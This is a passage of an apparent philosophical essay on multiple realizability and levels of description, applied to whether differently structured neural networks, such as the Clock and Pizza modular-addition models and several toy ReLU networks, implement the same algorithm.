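# Level of Description and Whether Different Neural Network Mechanisms Are the Same Algorithm

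## Multiple realizability, levels of description and circuits in neural networks

Two neural networks can learn the same task but develop internal workings that look different. Whether they are running the same algorithm is an open question in machine learning research. Philosophers of mind have debated a similar question since the 1960s, which is whether creatures with very different brains can share a mental state. In both fields the answer depends partly on *grain*, meaning how finely a description distinguishes states or processes. Two processes that differ under a fine-grained description can count as the same under a coarser one.

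On a clock, 10 plus 3 is 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Two of them, Model A and Model B, reached 100% accuracy. There are only 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so a researcher can check every one. Yet Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two models run "qualitatively different" algorithms. Model B adds two angles (the "Clock"), while Model A averages two points on a circle and works out which slice of the disc the average falls in (the "Pizza").

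Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined these architectures and trained models released by Zhong and colleagues. They reached the opposite conclusion, that both architectures implement the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes both as implementing one abstract procedure, with differences at a low level.

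Nobody disputes the scores. Some of the disagreement is about measurements, and better ones may resolve it. The rest is about what "the same algorithm" means, which measurements can't settle without a criterion for sameness.

### Putnam's argument and Fodor's extension

Early identity theorists held that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state, much as temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. In *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, Putnam (1975) set out what this view requires. There must be a physical-chemical state that an organism's brain is in whenever the organism feels pain, and only then. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses must all be capable of that state, and no creature that cannot feel pain may be capable of it. The match must hold as a matter of natural law, so it must extend to any extraterrestrial that turns out to feel pain.

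Putnam allowed that this was possible. He pointed out that the octopus eye and the mammalian eye have virtually identical structures, although they evolved from different kinds of cells, so evolution might conceivably arrive at one pain state everywhere. But the theory covers every mental state, so it is false if even one that mammals and octopuses share, such as hunger, corresponds to different physical-chemical states in the two. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that researchers could find such a case. The identity theorist could still declare "mammal state or octopus state" to be one physical state, but Putnam dismissed that as ad hoc.

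Some vocabulary helps here. A *realizer* is the lower-level state or mechanism by which a system has a function or performs a task. *Multiple realization* is one higher-level kind having realizers of different lower-level kinds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Putnam's argument comes down to two premises:

1. All mental kinds are multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds.
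2. A mental kind that is multiply realizable by distinct physical kinds cannot be identical to any specific one of them.

It follows that no mental kind is identical to any specific physical kind. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale disputed the claim of multiple realization. They argued that brains look so varied only because philosophers describe them in finer detail than mental states.

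Putnam proposed that pain is a *functional state*, identified by how it leads, given sensory inputs, to other states and to behaviour. He made this precise with a machine table, which gives the probability of each next state and each output for every combination of internal state and inputs. Systems built from different materials can satisfy the same table. Putnam also noted that one system can satisfy many tables at once, so he defined functional organization relative to a chosen description. He needed this to set up his definitions, but the choice of description matters much more when comparing neural networks, because two networks might share a table under one description and have different tables under another.

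Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from psychology to the sciences above physics in general. Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, applies to monetary exchanges, which people make with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. A physical description of them all would be a long list of alternatives with nothing interesting in common. Fodor accepted that each exchange is a physical event, but thought it very unlikely that the kinds in economics correspond to kinds in physics.

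### Problem, procedure and physical realization

Putnam's argument uses two levels, the mental and the physical. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing systems that process information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to the systems behind today's chatbots. The *computational* level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The *implementation* level describes how those representations and steps are physically realized.

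One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It has to total the prices, and the total must not depend on the order in which items are rung up. It can use the procedure children learn at school, writing the prices in decimal, adding the rightmost column first and carrying. A register that converts prices to binary, adds them and converts back solves the same problem by a different procedure. Cogs, transistors or a child with a pencil can all carry out the school procedure.

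So there are three questions to ask about any two systems, and it is easy to answer one of them with evidence for another:

- **Same outputs?** Do the systems compute the same *input-output function*, the same pairing of inputs with outputs, whatever steps they take?
- **Same procedure?** Do they go through the same intermediate steps, and so run the same *algorithm*?
- **Same parts?** Do they carry out those steps with the same components?

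A decimal register made of cogs and one made of transistors produce the same outputs by the same procedure, but have different parts. A decimal register and a binary register might produce the same outputs with identical transistors, wired differently, but use different procedures. Having the same parts or the same outputs therefore doesn't prove that two systems use the same procedure. Zhong and colleagues and their critics disagree about procedure.

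### What is inside a network

A *neuron* in an artificial network is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results together with a constant, and in a common design passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The number a neuron passes on is its *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and each layer uses the outputs of earlier layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network produces the right outputs. Engineers choose the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network follows.

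Models A and B are *transformers*, the design that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, lay out its components. Each item of input, whether a piece of text or one of the 59 numbers on the dial, first becomes an *embedding*, a list of numbers that the network has learned for that item. It is convenient to think of an embedding as a point in a space with many dimensions. *Attention* then moves information between positions in the input: for each position it computes how much weight to give to the others, and mixes in what it finds there accordingly. Blocks of ordinary neurons, which researchers call MLPs, transform the result at each position separately. Attention and MLPs both add their output to a running total, the *residual stream*:

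state after a layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

The final state is a sum, so researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components. The network converts this sum into *logits*, one score for each candidate output, and chooses the candidate with the highest score. Model B has ordinary attention, with weights that vary with the input, while in Model A Zhong and colleagues held the attention weights constant.

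Whether two models have the same outputs also depends on how finely we describe those outputs. Models A and B give the same answers, but Zhong and colleagues found that in Model A the logit of the correct answer depends strongly on how far apart the two input numbers are, and that Model B lacks this pattern. The models therefore compute the same input-output function if we count only the top-scoring answer as the output, but different functions if we count all the logits.

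### Circuits and interventions

Researchers often draw a network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows between them. A *circuit* is the part of this graph that produces a given behaviour. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, work through a well-known example, the induction circuit, which continues a pattern from earlier in a text. Suppose the text so far is "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The circuit uses two *attention heads*, which are units within the attention layers that each move information on their own:

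1. At the position of "sat", a head in an early layer records that the preceding word was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer looks for a position that carries this record, and finds "sat".
3. That head copies "sat" forward, which raises its logit as the next word.

The same two heads do this whatever words fill the slots, which is a good reason to describe them as following a procedure rather than storing memorized word pairs.

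The definition of a circuit does not specify how big a node is. A node could be an attention layer, a single attention head, a neuron, or a pattern of activation across many neurons. Two researchers who describe the same network at different levels of detail will therefore draw different circuits, and both can be correct.

Researchers also disagree about which of Marr's levels circuits belong to. Millière and Buckner place the search for circuits at the algorithmic level, because it abstracts from engineering detail. Ku and colleagues list circuits under implementation, with induction heads as their example. The question hardly comes up for a cash register, because an engineer first chose a procedure and then built hardware to run it. A trained network has no such history, so researchers have to argue for where its procedure stops and its machinery starts.

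Finding a circuit requires more than looking at activations, because a researcher may be able to read information off them that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and reconstructing the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent the word. Researchers therefore rely on *interventions*, in which they set an internal variable to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. The simplest is *ablation*, which means disabling some neurons and measuring how much performance drops. Ablation is imprecise because a single neuron often helps encode several unrelated things, and disabling it disturbs all of them.

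*Activation patching* is more exact. A researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on "The capital of Germany is", which it completes with "Berlin". Next, the researcher repeats the Germany run but replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carried information that the model used to choose between the two answers. The researcher finds the circuit by testing one component after another in this way.

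Patching of this kind is good evidence about which parts of a network matter, but weaker evidence about which algorithm the network runs. To claim that it runs a particular algorithm, a researcher also has to specify which intermediate value of the algorithm each activation represents and predict what swapping that activation will do.

### The universality hypothesis

Analyzing even a small network is slow work, and the findings apply more widely only if other networks are similar inside. The *universality hypothesis* is the conjecture that similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits. The Clock and the Pizza looked like a counterexample, which is largely why Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined the case. They reasoned that if small networks can learn unrelated circuits for one simple task, a large language model might hold many unrelated circuits for each of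 the things it does.

The plausibility of the universality hypothesis depends on what has to be similar across networks. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, on which networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, from strong universality, on which their internal representations converge as well. Strong universality therefore adds a claim about encoding. Marr counted encoding as part of the algorithmic level, but someone comparing activations might equally count it as part of the implementation.

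Barez and colleagues find support for weak universality in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models and tasks. They are more doubtful about strong universality, because the evidence comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity between activations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) interprets partly the same literature more hopefully. It reports that representations resemble one another across random starting points, network widths and architectures, and that the resemblance grows as models get larger and better. Caution seems right for now, since a trend in a fragile measure is hard to interpret.

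Whether two networks match can also depend on whether one regards the choice of axes as a real difference or a notational one. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), networks that start from different random weights learn the same features, but the feature directions line up only after one network's activation space is rotated to match the other's.

*What, Where, and How* (2026) breaks circuit similarity down in another way, by comparing two models of computer code across two languages. The same concepts had their own circuitry in both models, but the models processed those concepts at different layers, and the circuits built up differently from layer to layer. Because the comparison covers only two models, it cannot show whether these differences came from the training data, the architecture or the random starting point.

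## The grain-mismatch reply to multiple realizability

Putnam thought that a human and an octopus could both be hungry while their brains were in different physical-chemical states. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, object that he described hunger loosely enough to cover both animals but described brains so exactly that two species could hardly ever match. They argue that if he had used the same grain for both, he probably would not have found one mental state with two different realizers.

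Bechtel and Mundale expanded the argument in a journal article, *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999). Nikolinakos calls it the "grain argument" in *The Synesthetic Experience of Color and the Grain Argument* (2020). In *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023), Polger and Shapiro point to a related argument from 1983 by Berent Enç, who held that psychology and neurophysiology influence each other so much that their categories will end up covering the same cases. Polger and Shapiro, who are themselves critics of multiple realization, concede that fifty years of objections have not persuaded most philosophers.

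### Four premises

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Philosophers sort mental states coarsely. A human and an octopus both count as hungry, however differently they go about eating.
2. They sort brain states finely. Small physical differences are enough to make two brain states different.
3. The one-to-many mapping from mental states to brain states comes from this difference in grain.
4. At a matched grain, the mapping becomes one-to-one.

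The first three premises explain how someone could come to believe in multiple realization through faulty reasoning. They don't show that the belief is false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Only the fourth premise counts against multiple realization itself, and it needs separate support.

In the hunger example, the coarse description of the mental state is that it makes the animal look for food, which is true of both humans and octopuses. Bechtel and Mundale don't give the matching description of the brain, but it would have to be something like "activity in the parts that drive feeding", with nothing about cell types or wiring. Both animals presumably have that too. A fine-grained description covers how each animal looks for food, which foods it wants and under what conditions. An octopus hunting a crab and a person opening the fridge differ on all of these, so at this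 grain they have different mental states and different brain states.

| Grain for mental states | Grain for brain states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Coarse | One kind of hunger, one kind of brain state |
| Fine | Fine | Two kinds of hunger, two kinds of brain state |
| Coarse | Fine | One kind of hunger, two kinds of brain state |
| Fine | Coarse | Two kinds of hunger, one kind of brain state |

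Putnam's result is in the third row. The fourth row is the reverse mismatch, which makes one brain state seem able to realize several mental states.

A functionalist who defines hunger through its inputs and outputs still faces the problem, because these can also be described at a finer or coarser grain. For example, the behaviour that results from believing it is about to rain can be described narrowly as looking for an umbrella or broadly as avoiding getting wet. The same difficulty came up over whether to count all the logits of Models A and B as their output.

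The example's weak point is its coarse description of the brain. "The parts that drive feeding" identifies tissue by what it does, and anything that gets hungry will have some such part, so the description would guarantee a one-to-one mapping before anyone had looked at a brain. The argument therefore needs evidence that neuroscientists have coarse categories with more content than this, and much of the 1997 paper is an attempt to provide it.

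### The evidence from brain mapping

Bechtel and Mundale call the "brain state" in these debates something of a philosopher's fiction. They say neuroscientists work with something closer to activity in the same brain part or group of parts. This raises the question of how neuroscientists decide what counts as the same part.

Their main historical example is Korbinian Brodmann, who divided the human cortex into 47 areas at the start of the twentieth century. He drew the borders by cell type and the thickness of the cortex's layers. He also compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals, and gave the same number to areas he took to be counterparts in different species. His criteria were anatomical, but he wrote that his ultimate goal was a theory of function.

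Later mapmakers used function more directly. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David van Essen distinguished 32 processing areas in the visual cortex of the macaque. Cell structure, which Brodmann used, had helped identify only a minority of them. Topography, in which neighbouring points in the visual field project to neighbouring points in the area, helped identify about half. Patterns of connection helped identify nearly all. Bechtel and Mundale count both topography and connection as functional criteria, because an area's connections determine what information reaches it and its topography preserves the layout of the scene.

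So neuroscientists already use a grain coarse enough to identify the same brain area in many species, and they use function to draw its borders. Bechtel and Mundale conclude that this leaves little room for discovering one psychological function with different realizers. They also point out that researchers who learn from cases of brain damage assume that the damaged area does the same job in everyone. One such case is Paul Broca's patient "Tan", who lost articulate speech after damage to the third convolution of the left frontal lobe.

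This is respectable evidence about mammals but much weaker evidence about octopuses, which Brodmann's survey did not include and which were always the harder case for the identity theorist. Bechtel and Mundale also restrict their claim to "organic life forms", so it does not cover machines.

Knowing where a function happens is also different from knowing how the tissue there carries it out. Aizawa, in *Brain lesions and multiple realization*, illustrates this with a car's tailpipe, which is always at the far end of the exhaust system although manufacturers build tailpipes in many ways. Similarly, everyone might use V1, the first visual area of the cortex, for the same function, while its neurons are put together differently from person to person. In the discussion that followed, Pete Mandik replied that V1 is more than a place in the back of the head, because neuroscientists identify it partly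 by how its cells are organized. Another participant suggested that research often has two stages, first finding where a function happens and later how. Someone at the first stage need not have any opinion about multiple realization. That seems the more natural reading of the lesion studies, although Mandik is right that knowing the area tells us something about how it is built.

How much do brains vary within an area? Aizawa and Gillett, in *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, collect evidence from V1, mostly in animals:

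- Neurons there respond to lines at particular orientations, and the arrangement of these preferences differs between animals of the same species.
- Ocular dominance columns, which are strips of cortex that favour one eye, vary in size among normal macaques.
- Dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths on which neurons receive signals, change in length and head size over periods as short as three days, even in adults.

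Aizawa and Gillett take this as evidence that people have different neural realizers for the same psychological properties. They admit that neuroscientists can't yet connect these variations to a particular cognitive property. This admission matters because it lets Bechtel and Mundale reply that two macaques with different columns may also see slightly differently, and that finer measurements of their vision would show it. The variation is real, but it doesn't decide between the two views without matching psychological measurements.

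Both camps cite the same imaging methods as evidence. Individual brains differ, so researchers map each person's scan onto a common set of coordinates and average across people. Bechtel and Mundale are impressed that any pattern survives this, and infer that brains have a great deal in common. Aizawa and Gillett take the need for these corrections as a sign of how much individual brains vary. The surviving pattern supports a shared location, at the scanner's resolution, but doesn't show whether the circuits inside that location are alike.

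The most general argument from neuroscience that psychological states are not multiply realized is based on how useful neuroscience is to psychologists. If these states were multiply realized, the argument goes, facts about the brain would be of little help to psychologists, but they help a great deal. For example, lesion studies in monkeys led to the proposal that vision has one pathway for identifying objects and another for locating them, which behavioural data alone would probably not have suggested.

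Aizawa and Gillett reject the first step. A realizer has to produce the powers of whatever it realizes, so knowing about either one rules out some hypotheses about the other, however many realizers there are. They cite Brian Keeley's study of electric fish, some of which have independently evolved ways to avoid jamming one another's signals. Keeley found that studying the behaviour and studying its differing mechanisms constrain each other. I see no good way to defend the usefulness argument against this.

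 Its proper target is the view that psychologists can ignore the brain, which is a different view from multiple realization.

### The same in what respect?

Bechtel and Mundale's second diagnosis is that philosophers compared mental states and brain states without saying what the comparison was for. It makes little sense to ask whether two things are the same without specifying in what respect. Whether a person and an octopus share a mental state, for example, has no true answer independent of the purpose of the comparison. They can share one if we want to know whether they will look for food, but they don't if we want to know what they will eat and how they will get it.

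On this view, the purpose of an investigation justifies its choice of grain. Neuroscientists use broad categories because these let them predict how damage to a brain area will affect other individuals and species. A researcher tracking how one animal's dendritic spines change from week to week would need much narrower categories.

But a purpose can also justify the mismatch in grain that the argument rules out. In an example from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, runs to a phone and dials 9, then 1. We can predict from what the pedestrian saw, knows and intends that the next digit will be 1. People could learn the emergency number, notice the accident and press the buttons through countless different sequences of neural events and muscle movements, and a description of any one sequence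 would miss what the sequences have in common. Someone who wants to make this prediction therefore has a good reason to describe mental states coarsely, and doesn't make a mistake about grain by also reporting that the neural sequences differ.

Bechtel and Mundale could reply that a coarse neural description might support the same prediction. That may be so, but someone would have to find such a description, because fixing the purpose only determines what it would have to do and doesn't show that it exists.

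### Is there a common scale of grain?

To match two grains we need some way of comparing them. Aizawa (2007), in *What is “the grain problem”?*, asks what that could be. For psychology the idea is clear enough. Pain, vertebrate pain, mammalian pain and human pain form a series in which each category is a kind of the one before. It is much harder to give the corresponding series for brains, and the discussion went through several candidates:

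- *Brain cell, neuron, pyramidal cell.* Each is a kind of the one before, but Aizawa points out that these can't be the realizers that the argument needs.
- *Brain, occipital lobe, visual cortex, V1.* These are parts within parts. V1 is not a kind of visual cortex in the way that human pain is a kind of pain.
- *A statistical property of a network of neurons, then its exact wiring.* Brandon Towl suggested this one, noting that such properties can stay stable while the wiring varies. Aizawa doubted that a specific wiring is a kind of the statistical property.
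- *Neural processing after the retina, such processing in the ventral stream, such processing in V4.* Mandik paired these with seeing, identifying objects by sight, and identifying them by colour.

Mandik's proposal is the best of these, because both of his series consist of kinds and subkinds. Aizawa agreed that it made sense but thought it too narrow. The argument needs a scale for brains as well as minds, running from a state shared by humans and octopuses down to one person's hunger at one moment. V4 is an area of the primate brain, so a series that includes it won't extend to octopuses.

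Even if someone solved this problem, premise 4 wouldn't follow, because equally fine categories can cut across each other. Suppose psychologists sort the states of four animals, W, X, Y and Z, into two kinds, with W and X in one and Y and Z in the other. Neuroscientists also find two kinds, but they put W with Y and X with Z. Both sciences have two categories with two members each, so neither uses a finer grain in any obvious sense. Yet each mental kind occurs with both brain kinds, and vice versa.

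The mental and brain categories are bound to line up at the coarsest and finest grains. The mapping is one-to-one if all four animals share a single mental kind and a single brain kind, or if each animal has its own mental kind and its own brain kind. At grains in between, whether the categories line up depends on the animals. Defining "matched grain" as whatever grain makes the categories line up would make premise 4 true by definition and brain mapping irrelevant to it.

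So keeping the grain constant is hard, and doing it would not guarantee that mental states are brain states. We need instead a principled way to decide which differences between two particular cases matter. Lawrence Shapiro tries to provide one with a test on which a difference counts only if it bears on how the thing performs its function.

A more modest version of the reply avoids some of these problems. Bechtel and Mundale call multiple realizability a "bad wager", which is weaker than calling it false. The passage Aizawa quotes from their 1999 article also allows that the categories may need further refinement before they correspond. Read this way, they are asking for consistency. Anyone who counts every difference between two species' brains should not ignore every difference between their behaviours. We can follow that advice without a common scale, but it gives us much less than premise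 4.

### Inherited and independent similarities

Humans and macaques have similar visual areas partly because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Biologists call such traits *homologous*. Traits that are similar without common inheritance, for instance because two lineages evolved them separately, are *homoplasious*. In *Testing Multiple Realizability*, Kim (2002) argues that Bechtel and Mundale relied on homologous traits and that only homoplasious ones can provide evidence for or against multiple realizability.

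Ancestry would matter because if two species inherited both a function and the structure that performs it, their structures should match whether or not other structures could have done the job. If they evolved the function separately, a match suggests that there are few ways to perform it, and a mismatch suggests that there are several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro made a similar complaint in 2008. He thought that researchers should look for different brains with similar visual abilities, and that comparisons of homologous areas leave these out.

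Mark Couch defended Bechtel and Mundale in 2004. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that anyone who claims a case of multiple realization has to show both that the realizers are of different kinds and that their functions are of exactly the same kind. A critic needs to rebut only one of these claims, and can choose which one case by case. The critic can deny that visual areas in related species differ in kind, for example, or that the eyes of primates and octopuses have the same function. These eyes have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, so they respond to different stimuli and at different speeds.

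Couch's example meets Kim's demand for a case without shared inheritance. It is also the pair of eyes that Putnam described as virtually identical in structure. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Putnam was looking at the overall design and Couch at pigments and reaction times. Couch says that how to sort psychological states is an empirical question, and that scientists who discover a physical difference tend to look for a functional one. This is a fair description of good research. But it lets the critic reject any proposed case of multiple realizability by arguing either that the structures are the same or that the functions differ. If any measurable difference in performance is enough for a difference in function, the second argument will nearly always be available.

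Kim's distinction applies fairly well to neural networks. If two networks trained from separate random starting points share a circuit, that is some evidence that the task or the training method favours it. Networks adapted from the same trained model could share a circuit merely because the original had it.

### Coarsening and refining at will

Any two things match under a coarse enough description. Polger and Shapiro observe that digestion can be described as a function from undigested food to digested food, but that this is a poor reason to regard stomachs as computers. An identity theorist who saves the one-to-one mapping by calling the human and octopus states "neural activity related to food" does something similar, as does a functionalist who stretches "hunger" to cover anything that takes in fuel.

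One safeguard is to ask whether a coarse category helps explain anything. In *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences*, Weiskopf argues that genuinely distinct mechanisms share functional properties, and that we can see this without ad hoc coarsening. On his account, a functional property can count as a scientific kind if it plays a central explanatory role in a range of successful models of cognition. "Neural activity related to food" would be hard to justify by that standard.

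Refining the grain can go wrong just as easily. Bechtel and Mundale remark that when brain activity differs and mental states apparently don't, the usual reason is that nobody has used a fine enough grain for the mental states. This is sensible advice for a psychologist, but it is too convenient as an argument against multiple realization, because anyone can answer every possible counterexample by asking for more measurements. If we refine far enough, each person at each moment has a mental state that nobody else has. Mental states then map one-to-one to brain states, but we have no shared state whose realizers we could compare.

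In the discussion of *Why Multiple Realization Arguments don’t Refute Physicalism*, Aizawa objects to splitting a mental kind into subtypes whenever it turns out to have two realizers. He says scientists don't use most of the resulting subtypes. Scientists do sometimes split a kind, and memory, which researchers divide into separate types, looks like a clear example. In *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, Aizawa and Gillett (2011) address the claim that scientists always split kinds in this way. They argue that even the history of memory research is more complicated, and that whether psychologists split a category depends on the category and what they need it for in their theories.

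Describing a function in finer detail also reduces the number of systems that can perform it. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) argues that brain functions are so closely tied to metabolism and chemistry that few other materials could duplicate them. Cao accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards the view that only creatures built much like us have minds. But she is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization for very specific capacities tested under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties matter in those cases. She notes that some artificial networks are fairly successful alternative realizations of narrow cognitive capacities.

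The same choice of grain arises even for a capacity as narrow as addition modulo 59. Models A and B are alike if we describe them only as devices that turn two numbers into their sum, but so is any other device that gives the right answers. At the level of exact weights, even two networks of the same design will almost certainly differ if they are trained from different random starts. A dispute about whether Models A and B run the same algorithm therefore has to concern a level of description between these two.

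The part of the grain argument that survives is that anyone who calls two systems the same, or different, should state the grain and the purpose. If the purpose is to predict which answer Models A and B will each give, we can ignore the fact that Model A's logit for the correct answer depends on the distance between its inputs, but not if the purpose is to predict how far that logit will exceed the others. It is best to settle the grain and purpose before looking at the circuits, since anyone who chooses the grain afterwards can get either verdict.

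## Which differences between realizers count

In 2000, Shapiro proposed that a difference between realizers counts only if it affects how they perform their function. He explained this test with corkscrews.

### Shapiro's corkscrews

Two corkscrews that differ only in colour pull corks in the same way, so the difference gives us no reason to speak of two realizations. Shapiro thinks the same about two waiter's corkscrews, one steel and one aluminium, which he calls identical "relative to the properties that make them suitable for removing corks" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

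A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one differ in a way that does count. The waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that braces against the rim of the bottle, while the winged one has two arms that turn gears against a toothed shaft. These mechanisms pull the cork out, so the two corkscrews are different realizations. *Functional Kinds in the Special Sciences* calls the properties that enable a realizer to perform its function its *causally relevant properties*, and the test is whether two realizers differ in these.

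The test needs no common scale of grain, but it still involves choosing how finely to describe the realizers. Steel and aluminium count as the same because both are rigid. They would count as different if we described the atomic bonds that make each metal rigid, and those bonds are also relevant to pulling corks. If we described both mechanisms simply as leverage, the waiter's and winged corkscrews would count as the same.

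### Shapiro's dilemma

Shapiro used the test to argue against multiple realization. If two things that perform the same function don't differ in their causally relevant properties, there is only one realization, as with the steel and aluminium corkscrews. If they do differ, Shapiro argues, few or no laws will be true of both, so a science gains little by grouping them together. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but he calls generalizations like that "numbingly dull".

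Things can belong to the same functional kind even if their causally relevant properties differ. Waiter's and winged corkscrews both remove corks, even though only one of them has gears. The encyclopedia's stronger version, which denies that such things share a functional kind, therefore doesn't follow. The version about laws is better, although it treats a matter of degree as a choice between two options. Both corkscrews grip the cork with a metal spiral, so whatever we learn about how spirals behave in old, crumbling corks will apply to both.

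Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, thinks Shapiro underestimates how often realizers differ in relevant ways. Natural selection favours structures for their effects, so it can't distinguish between structures with the same effects. Given enough time, it will very probably produce different mechanisms for the same function. Biologists could say that all genes are made of DNA until they discovered retroviruses, whose genes are made of RNA. Rosenberg counts prions, proteins that pass on their shape, as a further exception.

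Training a neural network is similar to evolution in one respect, because it works by reducing errors in the outputs. But two networks of the same design start with the same kinds of parts, and the same rule adjusts them, so they have much less room to diverge than evolving lineages do.

Rosenberg's argument also makes laws about functional kinds harder to find. Shapiro answered that such kinds are useful even without laws, because they group things worth comparing. Comparing a camera eye with a compound eye, for instance, helps show which of their features matter for seeing. Rosenberg objects that "eye" then only labels something that needs explaining and doesn't help explain anything. This objection is serious for someone defending psychology as an independent science, but much less so for someone comparing two networks to find out which parts matter.

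### Four networks for one task

A small example makes the criteria easier to compare. The task is to output the larger of two non-negative numbers, x and y. Each network below has one hidden layer, and its output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Activations for x = 3, y = 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | max(0, x); max(0, y − x) | 3; 2 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
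| Reordered | max(0, y − x); max(0, x) | 2; 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Rescaled | max(0, 2x); max(0, 2y − 2x) | 6; 4 | ½ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 5 |
| Restructured | max(0, x + y); max(0, x − y); max(0, y − x) | 8; 0; 2 | ½ × (8 + 0 + 2) = 5 |

The original network takes x and adds the amount, if any, by which y exceeds it. The reordered network has the same neurons in reverse order, each with its original connections. The rescaled network doubles the weights into the hidden layer and halves the weights out of it. These changes cancel because doubling a hidden neuron's input also doubles its output. The restructured network uses different quantities. It adds the sum of x and y to the gap between them, then halves the result.

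All four networks give the right answer for every pair of non-negative numbers, but damage doesn't affect them all in the same way. If we disable the neuron that measures how far y exceeds x, the original, reordered and rescaled networks output 3 for inputs 3 and 5, while the restructured network outputs 4. The undamaged networks also differ on some inputs outside the task. For −3 and 5, the restructured network correctly outputs 5, while the others output 8.

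On Shapiro's test, reordering the neurons is like changing a corkscrew's colour, while restructuring the network is like changing its mechanism. The damage experiment also illustrates his point about laws, since what is true of the original network after damage is false of the restructured network after damage.

### Polger and Shapiro's conditions

Shapiro and Thomas Polger later turned the corkscrew idea into explicit conditions, which they explain in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if:

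1. one classification or model, S1, puts As and Bs in the same kind;
2. another, S2, puts them in different kinds;
3. the factors that lead S2 to separate them are among those that lead S1 to group them;
4. the relevant difference between them in S2 is distinct from the variation between them that S1 allows within the kind.

The Brains Blog's *Bird Brains* (2017) says that realizers must be "the same but different", which covers 1 and 2, and "differently the same", which covers 3 and 4.

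Digital and analogue watches are the same kind of thing when we are distinguishing watches from toasters. Polger and Shapiro exclude the hourglass because they don't think it is watch-like enough. If S1 sorts networks by their input-output function over non-negative numbers, the original, reordered and restructured networks belong to one kind. The restructured network would no longer belong if S1 also covered negative numbers, so whether two networks share a function depends partly on which inputs we care about.

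A jeweller who repairs watches will separate the digital ones from the analogue ones. The obvious S2 for networks sorts them by the quantities their hidden neurons compute. This separates the restructured network from the original but keeps the reordered network in the same group as the original. An S2 that sorts by which neuron comes first could still separate the reordered network from the original.

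The requirement that the separating factors also explain the grouping rules out that move. Godman, in a review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, explains it with mechanical and quartz watches, which differ in their source of energy and in how they control movement. The mechanical watch has a hand-wound spring and an escapement, while the quartz watch has a battery and an oscillating quartz crystal. These features also enable each watch to tell the time. Similarly, the restructured network gets its answer from the sum and the gap, while the original gets its answer from x and the excess of y over x. A neuron's position in a list doesn't help produce the answer, so the reordered network fails the requirement.

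Finally, the difference can't be ordinary variation within the kind. Two analogue watches don't count as different realizations just because one has a slightly longer minute hand or runs slow. For networks, the comparable variation might be in error rate. The original and restructured networks make no mistakes on the task, so the difference between them must be of another sort, and they meet all four conditions.

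The last condition used to be quantitative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2012 version required the difference in S2 to be *greater* than the individual differences that S1 recognizes. The newer wording suits networks better because changes in hidden quantities and changes in error rate have no common unit.

Applying the conditions takes a good deal of judgement. According to the encyclopedia, the 2012 version excluded camera eyes and compound eyes as a case of multiple realization, because they do the same thing in the same way when described coarsely and respond to different light when described finely. Yet Godman reports that Polger and Shapiro accept these eyes as a real case in their 2016 book.

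Polger and Shapiro's treatment of rewired ferrets is also debatable. Experimenters redirected nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that visual input reached the auditory cortex. The animals could see, but not as well as normal ferrets. Polger and Shapiro deny that this is multiple realization, partly because they think the auditory cortex does not process the input in a relevantly different way. They also argue that the difference in performance puts the two groups of ferrets in different psychological kinds. Godman finds this second argument too demanding, because psychologists routinely study capacities that vary from person to person. This objection seems right, and it applies to networks too, since two networks trained to 99.8% and 99.9% accuracy have surely not learned different tasks.

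### Aizawa and Gillett's account

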